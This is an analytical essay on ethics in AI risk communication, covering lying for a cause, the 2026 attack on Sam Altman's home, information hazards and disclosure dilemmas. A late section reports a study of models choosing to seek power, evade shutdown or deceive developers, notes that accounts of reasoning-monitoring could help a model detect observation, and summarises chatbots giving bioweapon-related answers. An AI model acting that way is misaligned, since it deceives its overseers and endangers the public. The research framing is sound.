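Christiano, whose silence Leahy and Alfour complained about, judges actions by their consequences, but he imagines that choosing an action lets everyone know he is the kind of person who would choose it, as he explains in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). If he is tempted to pass on a friend's secret, he considers what would have been lost if the friend had expected this and never told him. This test is hard for a public lie to pass, because the lie works only if people believe it. If people knew that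 a campaigner would exaggerate to prevent a catastrophe, they would discount her true warnings as well as her exaggerations.

Christiano thinks this pretence is fairly close to reality, because people form expectations of a speaker from his record, from the behaviour of others like him and from their own reasoning about what he would do. He also argues that a low risk of detection helps a liar less than it seems, because people react more strongly to cheating that they rarely catch. If they catch one kind half the time and another kind one time in 20, he expects each discovery of the second kind to change their opinion about ten times as much. He would still probably lie if declining to answer a question would give away a secret.

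Sissela Bok, the philosopher who wrote *Lying* (1978), proposes a test in three steps, which she described again in a lecture, *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life* (2006):

1. Look for an honest way to achieve the same aim.
2. Set out the moral reasons for the lie and the arguments against it.
3. Ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to those reasons.

Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, explains that Bok wants would-be liars to take the third step by consulting real people, including some with quite different allegiances. Liars convince themselves too easily that their cause is good, while people who have fallen for a lie almost never think it was justified. Because neither can be trusted to judge the lie alone, Bok asks what both could accept.

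The lie to the Gestapo passes this test, because reasonable people who knew about it would approve. The AI campaigner has trouble at the first step, because she could give legislators her honest estimate and ask for the same bill. If she expects her estimate of 10% to leave them unmoved and wants to say 50%, she has to defend the lie to people who think the true figure is close to zero, and who are among those she would be deceiving. They would want to know why she may decide for them how much danger to accept, and whether the investor may do the same. They seem unlikely to agree. Bok rejects the "noble lie" for the public good, and Rationale Magazine (2023) quotes her as calling such lies "the most dangerous body of deceit of all".

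One of Bok's examples is the influenza pandemic of 1918. Woodrow Wilson's government was trying to keep up morale for the war and had made it a crime to speak out against the government. Newspapers stayed cheerful while people died, and many repeated that people who washed their hands had nothing to worry about. Bok finds no outright lie about influenza by Wilson himself, but thinks free criticism might have saved thousands of lives. The officials were right that the war mattered, but they were so sure of it that they neglected the influenza, which killed more people.

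The Kantian objection is that a liar uses people. Immanuel Kant argued that the victim of a false promise cannot agree to what is being done to her, because the plan works only while she doesn't know about it. A voter deceived about AI loses the chance to decide how much she would give up for safety, though she may well share the campaigner's aim of preventing a catastrophe. Kant also held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is, which most people find too strict. A milder version of his view holds that deceiving someone wrongs her even when the lie is the lesser evil.

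### If the liar could be certain

Philosophers often set aside the practical objections by supposing that the campaigner knows the danger is real, that her lie will prevent it, and that nobody will find out.

| Reply | What is left of it |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | Nothing against this particular lie, because she has made no self-serving mistake. People who merely feel certain still have reason to doubt that they are in her position. |
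| Christiano's | Very little. His reasons depend on how other people form expectations, and he treats a case that nobody could discover or predict as extremely special. |
| Bok's | The test still applies, because it concerns what reasonable people would accept if they knew. But they might well accept this lie. |
| The Kantian | All of it. The voters still had no say. A strict Kantian would refuse to lie, and most other people would probably think that billions of lives outweighed the wrong. |

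Another objection is that lying is unfair even if no one finds out. Fullinwider describes Bok's liar as a free rider, who benefits from other people's habit of telling the truth without keeping to it herself. But unfairness seems minor compared with extinction, so this objection loses most of its force if she is certain to be right.

Yudkowsky considers refusing the thought experiment because no human could be so certain. But he calls this answer a dodge, since people do have to make such choices. For instance, people accept that every legal system will jail some innocent people to catch guilty ones. He limits his rule to humans, and thinks a reliable AI that power doesn't tend to corrupt might be right to kill one person to save five.

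He is right that the question deserves an answer, and the lie would probably be justified. But nobody who warns about AI is in this position. Experts disagree about the danger, nobody knows how well any proposed law would work, and a campaigner who lies can't be sure whether she will be caught.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An honest campaign has a 10% chance of winning a law that would prevent a catastrophe. A deceptive one has a 12% chance if nobody exposes it and 4% if somebody does. If *q* is the chance of exposure, the deceptive campaign's overall chance of success is:

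12% × (1 − *q*) + 4% × *q* = 12% − 8% × *q*

When the risk of exposure, *q*, is 25%, deception has a 10% chance of success, the same as honesty, so deception improves the chance of success only if the risk is lower than that. If one spokesperson has a 5% risk of being caught, her lie raises the chance of success from 10% to 11.6%.

Now suppose that ten people repeat the lie, each with an independent 5% risk, and that catching one exposes the whole campaign. The chance that at least one of them gets caught is:

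1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With ten spokespeople, the chance of success falls to about 8.8%, which is lower than if they were all honest. With five it would have been 10.2%, slightly higher than with honesty, and with six 9.9%, slightly lower. Each of the ten could be right that her own risk was small, even though together they would have made the catastrophe more likely.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

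| Ten spokespeople, with one assumption changed | Chance of exposure | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | 40% | 8.8% |
| Each runs a 2% risk instead of 5% | 18% | 10.5% |
| Only one shared document could expose them, with a 5% risk | 5% | 11.6% |
| An exposed campaign keeps an 8% chance instead of 4% | 40% | 10.4% |
| An exposed campaign has no chance at all | 40% | 7.2% |
| An unexposed lie achieves 16% instead of 12% | 40% | 11.2% |

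Deception beats honesty in four of the six rows, so the example doesn't prove that lying fails. It shows that a liar would have to know whether the risk of exposure is below the break-even level. That level is the gain from an unexposed lie divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from exposure, here 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25%. The number of lives at stake isn't part of this calculation, so it doesn't change which campaign has the better chance.

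The second row is the most tempting and probably the least reliable. Bok observes that liars tend to overestimate their chances of escaping detection. If the ten each put their chance of being caught at 2% when it is really 5%, they will expect deception to raise their chance of success to 10.5%, but it will actually lower that chance to 8.8%.

Christiano's point about rare discoveries also has a limit here, because public anger can't reduce this campaign's chance of success below zero. Even if exposure would destroy the campaign completely, the lie improves its overall chance whenever the risk of exposure is below about 17%. The expected harm of a well-hidden lie outweighs its benefit only if one also counts damage outside the campaign. Bok lists such damage among the "hidden risks" that liars forget. A lie may harm the liar's own habits of judgement, her profession, and trust in general.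 An exposed AI campaign could therefore reduce the chances of unrelated honest campaigns.

The example also assumes that winning is good. If the campaigner has misjudged the danger or chosen a bad law, a successful lie does harm, and people who might have corrected her will not have seen her real evidence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

If saving billions of lives can justify one lie, it may also seem to justify one murder. In Bill Moyers's television interview *Sissela Bok*, Bok described how people under threat decide to drop a principle "just for now", and her example was the principle against taking innocent life.

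Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It injured nobody. Police then found Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors allege in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had travelled to California to kill Altman, struck the building's glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. He was carrying kerosene and a document headed "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

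He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At an earlier hearing, reported by Courthouse News, she said he had no criminal record and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. The police were also considering whether he had help, and in June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

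Prosecutors have reason to stress planning and defence lawyers to stress illness, and both may be right. If the document is his, he almost certainly chose the target out of fear or hatred of AI.

#### Whether the warnings caused it

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer found that a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the charge more carefully, telling Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that prominent people who keep insisting that extinction is imminent can radicalise young, anxious followers without calling for violence.

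Weiss-Blatt also pointed to an earlier warning sign from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during a dispute in which he allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders. Two cases are too few to measure a trend, but they make it harder to treat the attack as a freak event.

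Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that campaign about AI. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can lead to violence, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who became violent after nobody listened to them.

Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and very few have attacked anybody. The warnings are therefore almost never enough to produce violence, though they may sometimes contribute to it. Even a message that makes only one listener in ten million dangerous will make some people dangerous if enough hear it. But someone in a psychotic state might have fixed on a different enemy if he had never heard the warnings. On the evidence, ideas about AI catastrophe probably shaped this attack, but nobody knows what the attacker would have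 done without them, so saying that campaigners caused it is an overclaim. Altman, the victim, had himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so blaming everyone who has issued such warnings would mean blaming him too.

#### How the groups responded

According to Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member.

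He had used both groups' forums, though. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over about two years, none explicitly calling for violence and one that it had flagged as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to The Decoder (2026), a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. On Stop AI's forum, he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it gave him a firm yes and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

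Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack took place. When she landed, she faced questions about a man she did not know. Anyone who justifies violence by its results should also count this harm to people trying to slow AI by lawful means.

### What a communicator owes listeners who might turn violent

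A researcher who believes there is a 50% chance of catastrophe has no duty to give the public a lower number. If she said 5% to keep a few unstable listeners calm, she would be lying to everyone else about a danger they have a right to judge for themselves. But she can foresee that some people will ask why such a great danger doesn't justify force, and she should answer them.

One argument against violence is that it would not work. Force in defence of others is normally justified only if the threat is close and reasonably certain, force has a good chance of stopping it, and there is no peaceful alternative. An attack on an AI company's chief executive would meet none of these conditions, because experts dispute the danger, the company would appoint a successor, its rivals would carry on, and legislators are already considering bills.

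If a speaker says only that violence would backfire, a listener may look for an attack that wouldn't. Yudkowsky's kind of rule is most useful here. He puts murder next to cheating, and says that people should not murder for the good of the tribe even when it seems to benefit the tribe. A speaker who has used the size of the stakes to excuse her own lies will find this rule hard to defend, because her listener can use the same excuse for violence.

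It is disputed how far a campaigner who lies is responsible if one of her listeners carries out an attack. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) summarises the philosopher Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total good they produce, holds people responsible for too much, including what others choose to do. Someone who agrees with Williams can say that the attacker is to blame for his attack, but this is harder for a campaigner who justified her lie by its total effects, because she has already claimed credit for what her listeners would do.

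On either view, she is responsible for what she gets wrong. Someone who believes that death is certain and only months away will see little point in petitions. If that is her honest assessment, she has to say it and also argue against violence. If she has rounded 50% up to certainty, or kept a dramatic deadline she knows is uncertain, she has deceived him and taken away one of his best reasons for patience. Nobody has shown that the suspect took his "midnight" from any campaign, but the Doomsday Clock and its imitators have made the image familiar, and it implies that very little time is left to pass a law.

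She can also offer him something else to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, though both groups had offered the suspect peaceful activities and he apparently never got further than their forums. A ban on violent talk protects a forum, but it may also end the only contact its members have with a person in trouble. A moderator who sees an ambiguous message could privately ask the person who wrote it what he means, and should call the police if he mentions a target or a plan.

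## How much dangerous detail a warning should contain

A researcher who warns the public that AI agents could hijack thousands of computers, or help someone make a weapon, has to decide how much to explain. More detail makes the warning easier to check, but it may also teach the method to people who already want to do harm and lack only that knowledge. Newspapers face a similar choice when they print conversations in which a chatbot gave dangerous advice.

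### Data, ideas, attention and templates

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts the risks of spreading true information partly by what the audience receives. Four of its types matter most for warnings about AI. The examples below are not Bostrom's.

| Type | What creates the risk | Example in a warning about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint | A report on an attack by AI agents prints the code they used |
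| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | A company announces that AI has found a weakness in a common kind of encryption, and others start looking for it |
| Attention hazard | Notice drawn to a known but especially potent option | A campaigner tells every audience which kind of attack governments are least able to stop |
| Template hazard | An example that someone copies, perhaps without noticing | Stories about treacherous AI give later AI systems a pattern to follow |

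Cutting code and recipes from a warning removes only the data hazard, the danger posed by the details themselves. A skilled attacker may need only the idea, and Bostrom points out that merely showing something to be possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can help others copy it. Drawing attention to a danger can also help an attacker, who would otherwise have to search among countless ways to do harm. The better experts become at identifying a society's worst weaknesses, the more useful their discussions are to its enemies. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

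Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme provides unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote to its military chief about these weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes him as saying that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", which he wrote the enemy had done by repeatedly expressing concern about how easily people could make them. The two men started the programme the next month.

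Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. According to George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, however, al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be right, since Tenet was describing such weapons in general and Zawahiri only biological ones.

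The programme failed. It had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, its first scientist could not get what he needed, and his successor had to abandon the laboratory when the United States and its allies attacked Afghanistan in 2001. The warnings had apparently given al-Qaeda a goal, but not the people, materials or practical skill to reach it. Many people who warn about AI say it could supply some of that skill. If they are right, a warning that did little damage in 1999 could do more now.

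This is also a reason against using warnings about bioweapons as a proxy for warnings about loss of control. Engineered disease carries the larger attention hazard, because a terrorist can't make use of hearing that an AI system might resist its operators.

Trying to silence a subject can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, add that a public row over whether scientists should have released a finding shows attackers which methods experts fear most. They therefore want scientists to think about disclosure before doing an experiment, when keeping quiet is still possible.

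### The least cautious person decides

A researcher who keeps a dangerous finding to herself may achieve nothing if a colleague publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why people publish such findings more often than they should, even when everyone means well.

Suppose that several scientists know the same secret, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each estimates the overall effect, and each estimate contains some random error. Anyone who mistakenly concludes that publication would be beneficial will publish, and the secret is then out for everyone. The most optimistic estimate therefore decides the matter, however sensible the average one is. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

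1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In one example, several people independently decide whether to publish something harmful. The harm equals one standard deviation of the error in their estimates, so each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication to be beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should ask what she would believe if she were the only one in favour of publishing. Everyone else's disagreement would be evidence that she had made a mistake, so she should require a larger apparent benefit before publishing. In a version of their model where a typical error has size 1, each of two people should publish only if the benefit looks greater than 0.54, and each of four only if it looks greater than 1.

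A group can also agree to decide together. A majority vote works well in the model, and people who can't communicate can each act on how they think a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would remove the bias towards publishing, although it has other drawbacks. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend some research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

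Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is the obvious counterexample. Most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear from history that more conformity would have helped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a rationalist forum, builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did damage, and that Ellsberg could have counted the wider public among the voters.

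The model also assumes that everyone is judging the common good, which was not true in Ellsberg's case and may not be true at AI companies. Employees who stay silent about a reckless executive may be protecting their salaries or shares, so their silence is little evidence of whether disclosure would help the public. The curse is therefore a weak argument against leaking emails that show an executive dismissing a warning. It is a much stronger argument against releasing working attack code, because colleagues who withhold the code probably fear the danger, and the release can't be undone.

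The same mathematics can produce too much secrecy. If any member of a review committee can veto a paper, the most fearful member decides, and the committee will suppress some papers that would have done more good than harm.

### What each side has right

The best argument for withholding a dangerous detail is that it can usually be published later but can't be recalled once it is out. Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard should generally make people more careful, since underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. The public also seldom needs the dangerous details. For example, a senator can decide whether to require outside audits of AI companies without learning how to repeat the attack that led her to consider them.

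People who favour publishing can answer that defenders need the details, and that nobody has a complete list of defenders. A security engineer at a small hospital may have to block an attack she has never heard of. Secrecy also hides errors. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment was known. As a result, fewer laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

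That kind of error would be especially damaging in a warning about AI. A company that says "our model can do something terrible, but we can't tell you what" may be telling the truth, but people who already suspect that such warnings are advertising can't check.

Most disagreements about a particular disclosure depend on three questions of fact:

- *What is already public?* Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Publishing one piece does the most harm when it is the hardest to find and the others are already known.
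- *What do attackers lack?* Only a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect instructions, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a banking program. An easily discovered fact adds little to what a few expert attackers can do, but it may give many unskilled ones something they would never have found.
- *Does a fix exist?* If it does, defenders can install it before the details come out. If it doesn't, withholding the details may protect people for a while, but it also keeps out some of those who might have found a fix.

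A method that needs a rare expert today may need only a chatbot in two years, so Lewis and colleagues advise people to consider future hazards as well as present ones.

### Four disclosures

#### Bird flu, 2011–12

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, found in the laboratory that it could become contagious among mammals. An advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing their papers as written, but was willing to have the conclusions published without the methods.

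The board's supporters feared that publishing the genetic sequences would make it much easier for someone to create a dangerous strain. Its critics replied that scientists who monitor bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a choice between two adversaries: publishing helps a malicious person, but secrecy leaves fewer people able to recognise a threatening change in the natural virus.

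Officials considered sending the full details only to people who needed them, but they could not set up a system for this quickly. In March 2012 the board examined revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* and *Science* published them in full that May and June. By then, anyone who had followed the months of argument knew what the experts were afraid of. No known attack has followed, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, because even if the risk is serious, an attack may not come for decades.

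#### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft researchers had more success with restricted access. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In 2023 the researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software failed to recognise them. They did all the work on computers, without making the proteins.

The researchers told the screening companies about the problem in confidence and spent ten months helping them improve the software. The improved software still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. The researchers' first attempt to publish failed because reviewers found the manuscript too vague. That complaint was reasonable, since a paper without details can't show that the problem or the repair is real.

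The researchers then proposed tiered access. The paper would describe the problem and the results openly, while IBBIS, an independent biosecurity organisation, would keep the sensitive data and code and release them to applicants after checking who they were and why they wanted access. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

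This worked partly because there were only a few screening companies and the researchers could reach them privately. Tiered access also has drawbacks. Someone has to pay for the checks for as long as the data remain dangerous, and a capable scientist at an unknown institution may find it harder to get approval than a mediocre one at a famous university.

#### The cryptography findings of late 2026

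On November 16, 2026, Anthropic privately showed several outside cryptographers a set of AI-generated results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Two weeks later, Anthropic published the results, and the cryptographers, who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

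The main result is a new quantum attack on some lattice systems. It shows that if engineers scaled up these systems in a certain way, security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But against the current US standards, the attack needs far more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical. Other results strengthened the case for a different kind of lattice system. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to prepare to replace individual methods if the attack improves, as CIRG expects it will.

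Publishing in full was therefore an easy decision. Attackers don't have the enormous quantum computer they would need, and cryptographers can start designing alternatives. The two weeks of private review also let the public hear from independent experts on the first day. In *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Woollacott (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

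Other discoveries stayed secret. The Record (December 2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that they concerned encryption now in use and had led US officials to urge a faster switch away from it, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and some of their rivals joined the US National Security Agency in calling for a faster switch.

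A security manager who read all this in one week was told that the published attack was no reason to hurry but that an unpublished one was. She could not check the second claim. The number of companies making it is some evidence, because competitors seldom agree to an expensive change for no reason, but several may have relied on the same briefing. There is a good case for secrecy, since replacing encryption across the economy takes years and a detailed paper could help attackers in the meantime. But even a warning without details is an idea hazard, because every group with a powerful AI model can learn from it that there is an attack to find.

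Officials could reduce the need for blind trust without revealing the attack. They could let a panel like CIRG examine it and report how serious it is. They could also promise that, by a certain date, they will either publish the details or explain why they still can't.

#### The PHP leak

Attackers and defenders had much less time in October 2026, when researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The PHP developers planned a coordinated disclosure, in which nearly 100 companies and other groups would prepare patched versions in secret and release them together on October 22.

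*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how news of secret flaws in PHP got out through an anonymous forum post, a leaked screenshot of an attack tool, and a short video that was soon taken down. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and the PHP team brought the release forward by a day. Daubois says the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details that website owners needed. People kept recommending one setting as the cure and never mentioned the temporary protection that worked. The leak alerted attackers and misinformed defenders, who would have been better off with either silence or a full explanation.

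Early on Wednesday the security company Chainguard released its repaired version more than six hours before everyone else. An attacker can find a flaw by comparing a repaired version with the old one. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the release by saying that his company had found the same problem in one night with an AI model and a simple prompt, that much had already leaked, and that other firms had seen attackers exploiting it. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, replied that the reports had described only people probing for a way in, and that Chainguard had acted without consulting the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately.

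Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that if probing justifies an early release, no embargo can survive, because somebody is always probing. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports exploitation attempts from October 17 and mass activity soon after the official release. The attempts began four days before the patch, which supports Lorenc's sense of urgency but does not show that any had succeeded.

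The episode closely resembles the unilateralist's curse. If each of 100 groups had a 1% chance of deciding to disclose the flaw early, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%. But Lorenc's first reason is an objection to embargoes themselves. An embargo relies on outsiders not finding the flaw for a few weeks. If an AI model can find it overnight, secrecy protects people for much less time, so developers may need to tell fewer groups and release fixes sooner.

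Secrecy among a small group can also let a problem linger. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a few PHP maintainers had known about the issue long before. They may not have realised how dangerous it was, and wider discussion might have revealed this. How much damage the flaws did is disputed. Ferreira's headline described attackers ravaging servers in early November, while Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked a month later whether the security industry had overreacted.

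The table compares the disclosures on the three questions.

| Case | Already public | What attackers lacked | Fix available | What happened to the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | The mutations, scattered across natural strains | The right combination, and laboratory skill | No | Journals published them after months of delay |
| Paraphrase Project | The AI design tools | The tested designs, and laboratory skill | Mostly | Approved applicants can get them |
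| Lattice attack | The encryption standards | An enormous quantum computer | Not yet needed | Anthropic published them after two weeks |
| Secret encryption findings | Unknown to outsiders | Unknown to outsiders | Yes, but slow to adopt | Still secret |
| PHP flaws | PHP's own code | Knowing where to look, which AI made cheap | Almost ready | Some leaked two days before the planned date |

### Proving that an attack exists without revealing it

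Zero-knowledge proofs, a tool from cryptography, seem well suited to this problem because they convince a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In principle, a researcher could prove that she knows how to break into a program without showing anyone the input that does it.

*Cheesecloth* (2023), by Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, produced such proofs for flaws in old versions of real software, including Heartbleed, a flaw in a program that protects web traffic. Those flaws were already public and repaired, so this was a demonstration. In March 2026, Google researchers applied the technique to an unresolved problem in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They estimated that a smaller quantum computer than experts had expected could break the encryption behind major cryptocurrencies. They published a zero-knowledge proof that they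 had quantum circuits for doing this, but withheld the circuits themselves.

The technique could answer some complaints about blind trust, especially for secret findings about encryption. But a proof that an attack exists is still an idea hazard, since others learn from it that a search will succeed. The proof also doesn't show how much the attack matters, which depends on how many people use the software and how quickly they can replace it. And the technique works only for claims that someone can state as a computation. A laboratory cannot use it to prove that a virus spreads between mammals, and an AI company cannot use it to prove that its next model will escape human control. For claims like those, outsiders still need to inspect the evidence.

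### When an AI model reads the warning

Bostrom's template hazard concerned people who imitate a bad example. AI models also learn from examples, and their training text includes research papers, news stories and fiction about AI systems that deceive and betray people. Some researchers worry that a model trained on enough of this text will learn that AI assistants are treacherous and behave that way itself. If they are right, warnings that describe such behavior could make it more likely.

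Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters) that differed only in the text about AI they had learned from. One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which meant dropping about 9% of the main training text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

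Each model then answered thousands of questions that described a situation and offered two actions. The bad action would help an AI system gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive its developers. Tice and colleagues had drawn one set of questions from articles about AI safety and written artificial documents to match it. They held back a second set, drawn from textbooks, to see whether any effect carried over.

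| Training text | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices on both sets of questions, so that text did make the models choose worse. But the filter removed novels, films and general news along with safety research, so the result doesn't show how much harm warnings do. Adding stories of bad behaviour raised the rate by only 6 points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. Adding stories of good behaviour had a far larger effect, which extended to the other questions. Many of those stories described an AI system that considered the harmful option and rejected it, so they contained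 much of the same material as a warning.

The models in the table had not yet gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a language model into a helpful assistant. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good behaviour made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on plenty of examples of it. But when they added these stories only near the end of the first stage of training, the harm lasted through post-training.

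Tice and colleagues tested small models on two-option questions, which is very different from having an agent work alone for a day on a company's servers. They did not have the resources to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance, and their post-training was simpler than that of the leading companies. Nobody yet knows whether the effect grows or shrinks in larger models.

The findings give AI risk communicators little reason to keep quiet. Developers choose what their models learn from, and they can add good examples far more easily than the rest of the world can stop discussing a danger. Silence would also deprive human readers of the warning. Tice and colleagues make an exception for some technical detail. A thorough account of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning might help a later model work out when someone is watching. A researcher who publishes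 one could mark the file so that developers leave it out of their training data, though this works only if developers check for the mark.

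## How journalists report dangerous AI capabilities

Unlike researchers, who can choose who sees their data, reporters write for everyone. Other outlets rewrite a striking story within days, usually without seeing the evidence behind it.

### What The New York Times published

On April 29, 2026, The New York Times published Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, an investigation that drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations scientists had given the newspaper. The Star reprinted the full text as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*.

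The Times article opens with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model before its release. He described a session in which the model's answers covered how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. At his request, the Times left out the pathogen's name and other specifics, because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, gave the Times conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but held back others that he considered too dangerous to share.

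For most of Esvelt's conversations, the Times named the chatbot and summarised its answer in a sentence or two. None of these summaries gives instructions, but one includes a way to spread an agent and another a type of target, and such ideas can be hazardous even without the details.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, so readers who could not see them could rely on the experts' judgment. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. It is unclear what the other five thought of the transcripts.

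OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the information public and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. The companies and the alarmed scientists may have disagreed partly because they had different users in mind. An answer that is useless to a beginner could still save an expert some time. The seventh paragraph reports that most experts say a major biological catastrophe "remains unlikely".

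### The road map and the repair

Esvelt and other scientists worried that articles about dangerous AI capabilities could guide people who want to do harm. They also hoped that public scrutiny would make companies improve their products.

Private reporting had already led the company that hired Relman to add safeguards after his test, though he thought them insufficient. Publicity is most useful when a company has heard the expert and done too little.

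It is hard to show that this article led to any fixes. Google may have tightened its models' safeguards before the Times called. According to Fortune (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft asked Congress in June for safeguards against bioweapons, but they may have planned to do so anyway.

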